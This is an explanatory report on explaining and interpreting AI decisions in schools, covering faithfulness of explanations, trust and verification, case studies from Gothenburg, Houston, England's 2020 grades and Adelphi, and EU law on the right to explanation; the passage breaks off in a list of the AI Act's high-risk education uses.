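# Explaining and interpreting AI decisions: trust and verification in high-stakes school decisions

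## What is the difference between explaining an output and interpreting a mechanism?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) date its start as a formal research programme to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began funding it. Schools and universities use AI, and much simpler software, to admit students, place them in courses, grade their work and identify those who seem likely to fail. The students affected often want to know the reasons for these decisions.

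Explaining an output means saying why a particular student got a particular score, for example that it was high mainly because of ten days' absence. Interpreting the mechanism means describing the calculation that turns any student's record into a score. A school can give the explanation without knowing the calculation, and a parent who hears the explanation may well take it for a description of how the system works.

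### Two systems in a school

An early-warning system is software that scores students by their predicted risk of failing or dropping out. It starts from a table with a row for each student and a column for each feature, which is a piece of input information such as days absent. A model, which is a mathematical function, turns each row into a number. A developer chooses only the function's general form. A computer then trains the model by adjusting the numbers in it, called parameters, until its outputs fit the records of past students whose results the school already knows.

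Logistic regression is one common form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on two features has produced this model:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 0.15 × (days absent) + 0.8 × (courses failed)

A student with ten absences and two failed courses has z = 0.1, and so a risk of about 0.52. Working systems use more features but can have the same form. *Machine Learning Grade Prediction Using Students' Grades and Demographics* (2026) describes a logistic regression, developed on 4,424 student records, with an accuracy of 94.6%. It also outlines how a school would use such a model. Staff enter data, the model returns a risk score, a dashboard shows teachers the students above a threshold such as 0.70, and the school offers those students tutoring or remedial classes. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) proposes something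 similar for online study, with scores at the end of week four and a call from a tutor for anyone above 0.30. A score of 0.52 would flag a student at the 0.30 threshold but not at 0.70, and nothing inside a model can explain that difference because people chose the thresholds.

Many early-warning systems use models that are harder to read. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) lists logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting as the usual choices. Random forests and gradient boosting both combine the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

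The second system is a language model that grades essays. Its input is text rather than a table of features. The text contains the instructions, the marking criteria and the essay, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model is a neural network, a large function built from layers of simple calculations, with parameters that can number in the billions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines such models as returning a probability for each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This process produces both the grade and the paragraph of reasons beneath it. Reasons that a language model writes for its own output are called a rationale.

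Either system can be a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. The essay grader is a black box in the first sense, even to the company that trained it. The two-feature formula above fits on one line, but it would be a black box in the second sense if a vendor refused to show it to the school. Afroogh and colleagues treat opacity as relative to the observer, so a model may be clear to its developer but opaque to a teacher. A parent who has never seen an exponential function may not understand the formula even when it is shown to them.

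### Three kinds of answer

A student who asks about the score of 0.52 could receive a post-hoc explanation, which the model itself or a separate procedure produces after the output exists. Some procedures, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, give each feature a number for its share in the result. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. For example, with three absences instead of ten, the score would have been about 0.28, below the 0.30 threshold. Someone can find this out without knowing the formula, by changing the input and observing the output. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that post-hoc explanation is the only approach open to people who can only change a system's inputs and observe its outputs.

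The school could also hand over the formula. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches every output, so there is no separate explanation procedure whose accuracy could be doubted. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes three ways a model can be transparent. It is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as the reader can with the example above. It is decomposable if each part has its own meaning. For example, each day absent adds 0.15 to z. Its training is transparent if mathematicians can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

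A model can have one of these properties without the others, and none of them follows from the type of model alone. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features, or a deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age. The 0.15 in the formula could change in the same way if the developer added a feature for chronic illness.

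Nobody can read the essay grader like this, but researchers can study it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) briefly defines mechanistic interpretability as a field that aims to explain how trained neural networks work by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. Researchers examine the network's components and the intermediate values they compute, and try to establish which of them cause the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares this to the way scientists study physical systems and the brain. The comparison also fits the work involved, since researchers end up with hypotheses to test and seldom with a formula they can read off.

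| | What one examines | Who can do it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation of one output | Usually inputs and outputs | Anyone with the right software; for a rationale, anyone who can type the question | Permission to run the model on chosen inputs |
| Inherently interpretable model | The model's own rules or weights | A person who knows the features and the form of the model | The complete model |
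| Mechanistic interpretability | Components and intermediate values of a neural network | Specialist researchers | The network's parameters and its internal values as it runs |

A school that rents a language model over the internet normally has only the access in the first row. The rows overlap somewhat, because some post-hoc methods use information from inside a network. Lipton mainly distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, but says this division is useful for organisation and not absolute.

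### A dispute over words

Researchers do not agree on how "explainable" and "interpretable" differ. Some use "explainable" for the first row and "interpretable" for the other two. Lipton found in 2016 that interpretability had no agreed technical meaning, and it still has none. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) compares the definitions in thirteen works, and they conflict. Tim Miller equates the two words. Adadi and Berrada call them closely related and observe that researchers often use them as synonyms. Rudin distinguishes an interpretable model, whose form is constrained so that people can make sense of it, from an explanation, which is a second model built to imitate a black box. Berente and colleagues treat explainability as a property of the algorithm and interpretability as something that depends on the particular person trying to understand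 it.

Official documents define the two terms differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses Rudin's distinction in *AI RMF 1.0*, its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. There, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and "how" it made a decision, while interpretability concerns the meaning of the output and "why" the system made that decision. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges that the terminology is inconsistent and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, sorts the research literature into three positions, which are that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, that the reverse is true, and that the two do not differ.

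A university that writes "the system must be explainable" into a contract could receive a readable formula, a bar chart showing each feature's share, or a paragraph of generated prose. A vendor could defend any of these with a respectable definition of "explainable".

From here on, "explanation" on its own means a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output given after the fact. An "interpretable" model is one that a person can read. Interpreting a mechanism means reading such a model or investigating a neural network's internal computation. These definitions are close to Rudin's, but using them doesn't require accepting Rudin's view that schools and courts should prefer readable models.

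### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two separate qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which can be plausible without being faithful. It learns to produce explanations that people find sensible, but nothing in that training requires its explanations to match the calculation they are supposed to describe.

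Suppose an AI essay grader gives an essay a C and comments that the argument lacks evidence. The teacher rereads the essay, agrees, and passes the comment on. If the same essay with two added paragraphs of filler gets a B, then length affected the grade, but the comment didn't mention it, and the teacher couldn't have discovered this by judging whether the comment was right. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval measures only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the model works, because people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and need no explanation.

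Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't prove that the explanation describes the model accurately. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be a false description of the model.

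Human decision-makers have the same weakness. Lipton cites reporting and research according to which college acceptances credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be unattainable, but they want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. How to measure that remains an open question. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

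### Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a decision does not establish that the decision is acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a work on what records of decisions must contain, adopts a distinction from earlier research between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), on AI in the public sector, makes nearly the same distinction between understanding a system's technical workings and understanding the norms and reasons that govern its decisions and its use.

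Suppose a school moves every student with a dropout score above 0.30 out of an advanced class. The statement "Ten absences and two failed courses produced a score of 0.52" explains the model's output but does not justify moving the student. To justify the move, the school would need to say why a prediction of dropout is a proper ground for placement, why the threshold is 0.30, and who had the authority to set it. These reasons are not in the model, so no method of examining its internals can find them.

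The input data may also be wrong. Suppose a clerk typed 10 absences where the attendance register had 1. The explanation "ten absences" would be faithful, since the model did use that number, but the score would still be a mistake. With one absence, it would have been about 0.22. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the general point that the source of an erroneous decision can lie outside the model's internal logic.

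People also confuse explaining a model with explaining the world. If absences raise the score, they may be causing dropout, and better attendance might prevent it, but illness or a night job could be causing both. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) warns that a model can accurately identify who will drop out without identifying why, or what the institution could do about it.

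### Trust, trustworthiness and verification

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of a system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) adds that trust always concerns a particular expectation, which it calls a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can meet that expectation. An essay grader might be trustworthy for ranking essays roughly as teachers do but not for treating second-language writers fairly.

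Trust is warranted, on this account, when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is to imagine changing the model and ask whether the trust would change too. Counsellors who trust an early-warning system because its dashboard looks professional would still trust it if the vendor quietly swapped in a worse model, so their trust is unwarranted even if the current model is good. Reliance is different from trust. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines it as a decision or action that takes the AI's recommendation into account. A counsellor may distrust a score and still act on it because the head teacher insists. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

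Verification means checking by evidence that a decision is correct and followed the rules that should govern it. For the early-warning score, someone could compare the input with the attendance register, recompute the result, and look up how many of the students flagged last year dropped out. A second teacher could grade the essay without seeing the first grade. Afroogh and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for protocols in which qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They stress that such tests don't require any claims about how a system works internally.

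That last point conflicts with a widespread belief that users can trust and check an AI decision only if someone explains it. NIST asked, "why else would we trust AI's decisions?" when it introduced its draft principles for explainable AI. The belief is common in education as well. *EduRiskX* (2026) describes teachers as understandably hesitant to intervene based on an opaque probability, and *Beyond classical and contemporary models* (2025) holds that risk scores without a readable justification seldom persuade tutors to act. Both works present a new system as the solution, which is a reason to treat their accounts of the problem as hypotheses. As for checking decisions, *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) states without qualification that contesting a decision requires an explanation.

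An explanation is only one basis for trusting or checking a model's decisions. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues allow two routes to warranted trust. A person may follow the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning, or may rely on a record of tested behaviour, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The second route needs no explanation, but the test must resemble the cases to come and measure the right thing. Lipton argues that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should earn it, and interpretability would serve no purpose. Lipton replies that people often also want qualities such as fairness, which they find hard to put into a test. For checking a decision, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of a model's uncertainty about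 that decision, which doesn't explain it but can help a student argue that it should not stand.

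## Why do people demand explanations of school decisions?

People seldom ask for reasons when a wrong decision does little harm. If a program gives a pupil an arithmetic exercise that is too easy, the teacher can set a harder one the next day. A decision is high-stakes when it is hard to reverse and limits later options. A university that rejects an applicant in August has usually given the place to someone else by September, and a thirteen-year-old who misses the advanced mathematics class may lack the courses that an engineering degree requires at eighteen. In schools, most students are minors, who depend on an adult to notice a mistake and challenge it. Students also cannot choose which system is used, since the law requires children to attend school, and even university students cannot pick the software that checks their essays.

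Software now plays a part in such decisions at most stages of education. In 2025 Virginia Tech announced that an AI model would replace one of the two people who score each applicant's essays, and that a second person would score them if the first two scores differed by more than two points out of twelve. Texas has used software to score written answers in its state tests since December 2023. Swedish municipalities have been allowed to let software decide which school a child attends since July 2022. Universities also run the early-warning systems described above. A national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, found that more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used AI-detection tools to check for cheating in the 2024–25 school year.

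Four disputes show what people lacked when they asked for reasons. Three involve students, and one involves teachers whose jobs depended on a score they could not check.

### Gothenburg's school places

In spring 2020 the city of Gothenburg used software for the first time to allocate places in its municipal schools. Administrators had previously used spreadsheets. About 12,000 pupils were due to start at a new school, and on 30 April their parents found the results on the city's website, with no reasons given. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer whose son was one of these pupils, tells the story in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). The software had spread her son's class over eight schools and sent four children from the same block to four different schools.

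Swedish law gives children the school their parents choose, unless that would keep another child out of a school near home. If a city ranks children by distance, it must use the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured straight lines instead. A wide river runs through the middle of the city, so a school could be close on the map but an hour away by tram, bus and boat. The software also gave too little weight to parents' choices. Each wrong placement led to others, because a child sent across the river took a place from a child who lived there, who then needed a place elsewhere.

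The city did not tell parents that software had produced the placements. Kronblad asked for the code in about 20 emails and never received it. The pattern emerged because parents telephoned one another, compared results and went to the press. In March 2021, city auditors gave the schools committee their most serious grade of criticism, as the city's own announcement confirms (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). According to Kronblad, the auditors found that headteachers and the software's developers had warned the school authority about the straight-line distances. Some school addresses were wrong too. Staff had made only a few spot checks, and the official who formally took the decisions had not seen them.

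Published counts of the misplaced children run from 450 to "thousands", mostly because they measure different things. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022) has the clearest definition, counting over 1,000 children in schools where lawfully written code would not have put them. The figure of 450 comes from Kronblad's chapter and covers only children placed beyond the city's own distance limit, to whom the city offered new places. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020) reports about 500 new decisions, but includes pupils who were entitled to a new place for other reasons. In an article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS, 2025), Kronblad says that about 700 children had to finish lower secondary school at the wrong school. These numbers roughly fit if the software misplaced somewhat more than 1,000 children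 and the city then moved 450 to 500 of them, though this is an inference and the categories do not match exactly. "Thousands" may include everyone whom the chain of errors displaced, or may just be imprecise.

The city mostly corrected errors that a parent could prove with a map. Göteborgs Stad's *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020) gives the distance limits as about two kilometres for the youngest pupils, four for years 4 to 6 and eight for years 7 to 9, measured along the walking or cycling route. A family eleven kilometres from its school could therefore show that something was wrong without seeing the code. But if the family lived five kilometres away and had not chosen the school, it could not tell whether the placement was lawful, because that depended on who else had applied and where they lived. According to the same notice, 13% of pupils got none of the schools they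 asked for, up from 4% a year earlier. The city warns against comparing the two years because parents could list five schools in 2020 and only three before. However, a longer list should have made it easier to get one of them.

In May 2020 Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole process, including the code. She did not appeal her son's placement, because moving one child would have left the other errors uncorrected. She argued that the software had made the decisions by itself, which the law did not yet allow in municipalities, and that it had applied the wrong rules. Her evidence was a statistical analysis of the placements, from which she inferred how the code must work. The city answered that staff had made the decisions with the software's support, but by her account it offered no evidence for this.

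The court held that Kronblad had to disprove the city's claim, and that an analysis of the results was not enough. To win, she would have needed the code, which the city had not given her. The court neither asked for the code nor shifted the burden of proof to the city, though Kronblad argues that Swedish procedure allowed both. An appeal court refused to hear the case. Kronblad sent the auditors' report to the Supreme Administrative Court, which also refused to hear the case, without giving reasons. This account of the proceedings comes from Kronblad, the losing party. By her account, the challenge failed because of the burden of proof, and no court ruled on whether the code was lawful.

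### Houston's teacher scores

A US federal court had faced a similar obstacle three years earlier and treated it very differently. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS is a "value-added" model, meant to measure how much a teacher adds to students' test results. It takes the difference between the average growth in a class's scores and the state average, then divides that difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A teacher who scored 2 or more was rated "well above" expectations, and one who scored below −2 was rated "well below". A teacher on −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one on −1.99, although the difference was meaningless.

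For two years, these ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and individual teachers sued.

According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district gave teachers an overview of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. SAS kept the equations and source code as trade secrets, even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. The district accepted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct one, because it would have to pay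 for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

The Houston teachers did not have to find an error in their scores to succeed on this point. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed over traces of cocaine in urine samples that had since been destroyed. They had been told how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but an appeal court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a chance for them to test the samples. Smith reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to check their own scores, which a general explanation of the method did not provide. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy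 and leave the secrets alone.

Smith allowed only the procedural claim to go to trial. He separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the question of whether the score measured good teaching. On the second, he sided with the district because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools as long as they are rational. He also rejected the claims that the system was too vague and that it treated teachers unequally. The parties settled before trial, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the union's press release, which Ravitch (2017) reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said this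 ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### England's exam grades

Openness about the method did not save England's grading system in the same year as Gothenburg's failure. The government cancelled the summer exams of 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for the grade that each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. It expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so for most groups it used only the ranking. A formula then set the share of a school's students who could receive a given grade:

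share = C + r × (q − p)

Here C is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in the subject in recent years. The predictions q and p are based on students' earlier exam results, q for the 2020 group and p for the previous groups, and r is the proportion of the 2020 group whose earlier results were on record. If C is 10% for an A or better in chemistry, q is 14%, p is 12% and r is 1, then 12% of the 2020 group get an A or better. In a class of 25, the three students at the top of the ranking get at least an A and the fourth gets at most a B, whatever her own work was like.

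Ofqual barred schools from telling students their teacher-assessed grades or their rank before results day. It published the formula that day, 13 August, in a technical report of more than 300 pages. About 39% of A-level grades, which decide university entry in England, were lower than the teachers had proposed. Very small groups had received the teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they have more small classes. Students protested and lawyers prepared challenges, though no court ruled on the matter. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave in and awarded each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's grade. By then, some universities had filled the places that students had lost.

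The formula worked as Ofqual intended, but people protested against its rule that the results of earlier students at the same school could cap a student's grade. Publication let outsiders identify that rule within hours, whereas auditors took almost a year to confirm the one in Gothenburg. Openness does not fully explain the speed of the reversal, since the grades affected hundreds of thousands of families at once and the government was under heavy political pressure.

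### An AI-detection score at Adelphi

Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, enrolled in a support programme for autistic students. In November 2024 he handed in a history essay, written with help from one of the programme's tutors. Turnitin's software, which checks student work, gave the essay an AI-generated score of 100%. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Newby denied the accusation and sent in results from two other detectors, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

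The next day the professor wrote to Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and advised him to object again. Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found that the professor's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards. The officer did not explain why two contrary results were given no weight.

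Newby sued, and in January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber, 2026). The judge held that the professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else depended. The university had also broken its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser, ignoring his evidence, and asking the officer who made the decision to hear the appeal. According to Newsday, Adelphi had argued in court that Turnitin is reliable and that the professor had also drawn on the essay's content and his own grading experience.

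Newby knew what he was accused of and on what evidence, but he had no independent person to weigh his reply. CBS News quoted his mother as saying that the family had to go to court "for him to be heard". The judge did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether Newby had used AI, and she did not say that the university owed him an explanation of the score.

### Secrecy, complexity and bad administration

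Only the Adelphi case turned on machine learning in the usual sense.

| Case | Method | What the person affected could see |
|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg | Fixed rules about distance and preferences; no machine learning | The placement; the city withheld the code |
| Houston | Statistical model fitted to test scores | The score and a general description; the equations and code were trade secrets |
| England | Published formula combined with teachers' rankings | The grade and, from results day, the formula |
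| Adelphi | Detector trained by machine learning | The score and the professor's report; the model belongs to the vendor |

The models in Houston and England did use numbers estimated from past results, so the distinction is not sharp, but a statistician could have followed either on paper. Gothenburg's rule was simpler still. Kronblad likens the system to "a white box being wrapped up in black paper". She and two colleagues call the wrapping "organizational ignoring". *Justice blind to algorithms?*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, explains the term as a pattern in which institutions keep themselves and others from seeing an algorithm's faults. No technique for explaining complex models would have helped her, because the problem was that the city did not answer her emails. Handing over a document ends this kind of secrecy, but a neural network is still hard to interpret after its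 owner has handed over everything.

Tim Worstall argues in the Adam Smith Institute's *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI* that Gothenburg's problem was bureaucracy, not algorithms. He writes that people always make mistakes, and that the harm came from officials who refused to admit one and correct it. He thinks markets correct errors in a way that bureaucracies do not.

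The city's own inquiries support much of this. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that an outside review found unclear management, instructions that changed during the work and no system for handling cases. Parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual officials, although the reviewers found no wrong placements caused by this pressure in the cases they sampled. The plan in Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) included rewriting the placement rules to follow the education act more closely, so the city's rules needed work as well as its code. Vinge and Fjaestad write that most AI scandals have not really been about technology.

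But the software changed what bad administration could do, because one wrong instruction affected thousands of linked decisions at once and no official had to consider any of them. An administrator who placed children by hand might have made many mistakes, but would probably have noticed the river. According to Kronblad, the auditors found that the authority had avoided reviewing the placements because it feared that staff would be tempted to alter them. Officials treated the program's output as safer than their own judgement, a problem specific to automation. Worstall's remedy also fits Houston badly, because there a private company held the secrets, its customer had not checked the product, and teachers got relief through a court.

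### What an explanation is for

People who ask for an explanation may want quite different things from it, and what satisfies one purpose can be useless for another.

One purpose of demanding an explanation is to find errors, which usually takes data more than reasons. A Houston teacher needed the test scores and a way to repeat the calculation. Her own students' results would not have been enough, because each teacher's score depended on all the others. In Gothenburg, a placement with a clear explanation could still have been wrong because of a mistake about another child several steps earlier. Parents learned more by pooling their results than any of them could have learned from a letter about one child.

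Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know its grounds and needs a hearing from a person who can change it and is obliged to listen. Newby had the grounds within days. Kronblad went to court with a fairly accurate reconstruction of the code, but lost because she bore the burden of proof. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's note on the Adelphi case, advises private schools to have appeals heard by someone who took no part in the original decision, which is unrelated to how a detector works.

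Students and teachers may also want to know what to change, which requires an explanation that identifies something they can control. A warning that absences are raising a student's risk score may help in this way. A student in England who read Ofqual's formula could see that she had needed a higher place in her teachers' ranking or a school with better past results, but by August she could change neither. Daniel Santos, an award-winning Houston teacher whom EVAAS had rated ineffective, asked after the settlement for a system that "provides good feedback". A value-added score can show a teacher that students' results grew less than expected, but not which lessons went badly.

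The last purpose of an explanation is to show that the authority had the right to decide as it did. Vinge and Fjaestad hold that understanding how a public body reaches its decisions may matter as much as fair outcomes or the chance to appeal. They cite another contributor to their book, Karim Jebari, who observes that nobody would accept a coin toss in place of a trial, even if it happened to produce the same verdict. Publishing a method lets people judge whether it is legitimate but does not make it so, as Ofqual discovered.

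### Vredenburgh's argument

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a single foundation for most of these purposes in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She argues for a moral right to explanation, whether or not statutes provide one. She bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is a person's ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within an institution.

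People need explanations to advocate for themselves both before and after a decision. Beforehand, they need to know the rules so that they can plan. A student who knows how a university weighs grades and essays can decide where to spend her time. Afterward, they need to know how the institution applied its rules so that they can point out a mistake or unfair treatment and hold someone responsible. They also need to know the purpose of the rules so that they can dispute the rules themselves as well as how they were applied. Vredenburgh then argues that this interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to impose a duty on others when an institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically leave it. Officials there control goods that people need, and people have little protection except their own ability to speak up. Schools fit that description closely, for the same reasons that make their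 decisions high-stakes.

On this view, an explanation has value even when the decision was correct. If Gothenburg's code had been lawful and every child had got the right school, parents would still have received a result without reasons. They could not have planned for it or known whether to object. Someone who values explanations only as a way to catch errors would see nothing missing in that case.

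One objection to this argument is that explanations can help people game the system. Students who know exactly what triggers a cheating detector can write around it, so a university might reasonably keep that secret. How much this matters depends on the rule. If a school reveals that attendance lowers a risk score and students respond by attending, the disclosure has only helped. But when people can satisfy a measure without doing what it is meant to track, disclosure has a drawback that someone has to weigh against the interest in self-advocacy.

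Kronblad's experience raises a more troubling objection to Vredenburgh's argument. She supports transparency but thinks that it places "almost impossible demands on individuals", who would have to interpret complex systems themselves while seeing only a small part of the data. Appeals also favour families with knowledge and time, and even Kronblad, a lawyer with a doctorate in digital transformation, lost. She would put the burden of proof on the authority in such cases and let courts review the code as a whole, while Vinge and Fjaestad propose that independent auditors check algorithms as they do company accounts. This does not refute Vredenburgh, because people can also advocate for themselves through others. In Houston, a union with more than 6,000 members brought the case and paid for an expert, although even the expert could not reproduce a single teacher's score.

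## What does the law require a school to explain?

Vredenburgh argues for a moral right to explanation. The European Union and the United Kingdom have made part of it a legal right, and California and Colorado will have weaker versions from January 2027. All these rights have conditions that many school decisions do not meet, usually because a staff member took part in the decision or the law does not cover that kind of institution.

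### When a machine decides alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers schools and universities as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities list university admissions as an example of a decision with such effects.

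An institution may still make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, state their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone subject to a solely automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and likely consequences.

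The word "solely" excludes many decisions. A university that automatically rejects every applicant with a score below 70 makes a solely automated decision. The decision is not solely automated if a counsellor reads a dropout score, talks to the student and then decides what to do. If a clerk approves every score without looking, the decision probably still counts as solely automated. Under the authorities' guidelines, token involvement does not count, and a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result.

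In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on what EU law means, took a similarly broad view in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court held a credit score to be itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing or ending a contract. The same reasoning could cover a vendor's admissions score that a university nearly always follows, although the case was about contracts, not school places.

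This gives institutions a reason to insist that people made the decision. Ofqual argued in 2020 that its grading formula involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam-board staff had taken part. Gothenburg made much the same claim in court. A student would need to know how often staff depart from the software's result to test such a claim, and usually only the institution has that figure.

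### What counts as meaningful information

The leading case on Article 15(1)(h) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found this inadequate. To enforce that ruling, a second court had to work out exactly what information the company owed her.

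That court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that the company list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was true. There was reason for suspicion, because the information the company had sent her showed very good credit standing.

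In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision worked and of its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. It must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. Just handing over a complex formula or algorithm does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. An institution must still explain its system even if it is complicated. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

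The ruling interprets a general provision, so it should apply to schools as much as to credit agencies. Sending parents only the formula of the two-feature early-warning model would not count as an explanation in the Court's sense. The school could instead say that the score would have stayed below the threshold with three absences rather than ten. This is easy to understand but leaves out the failed courses, so the school should also list the data it used. Under the GDPR, information for a child should be in language that a child can follow.

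The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that an explanation be faithful. An essay grader's rationale that is only plausible should therefore fall short, but a student can't easily tell whether the one she received is faithful. The Court of Justice did not say that CK could demand the expert's list of other people's scores. It pointed out that she could check the accuracy of her own data under the general right of access in Article 15, and that the company would have to explain its actual profiling if this differed from what it had told her.

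Trade secrets and other people's data can limit what a person receives, but the company does not decide how much. If the company believes the information contains either, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Houston court did not order such disclosure.

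### The AI Act's rules for schools

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on AI systems according to the risks of their use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, four of which are in education:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
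- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

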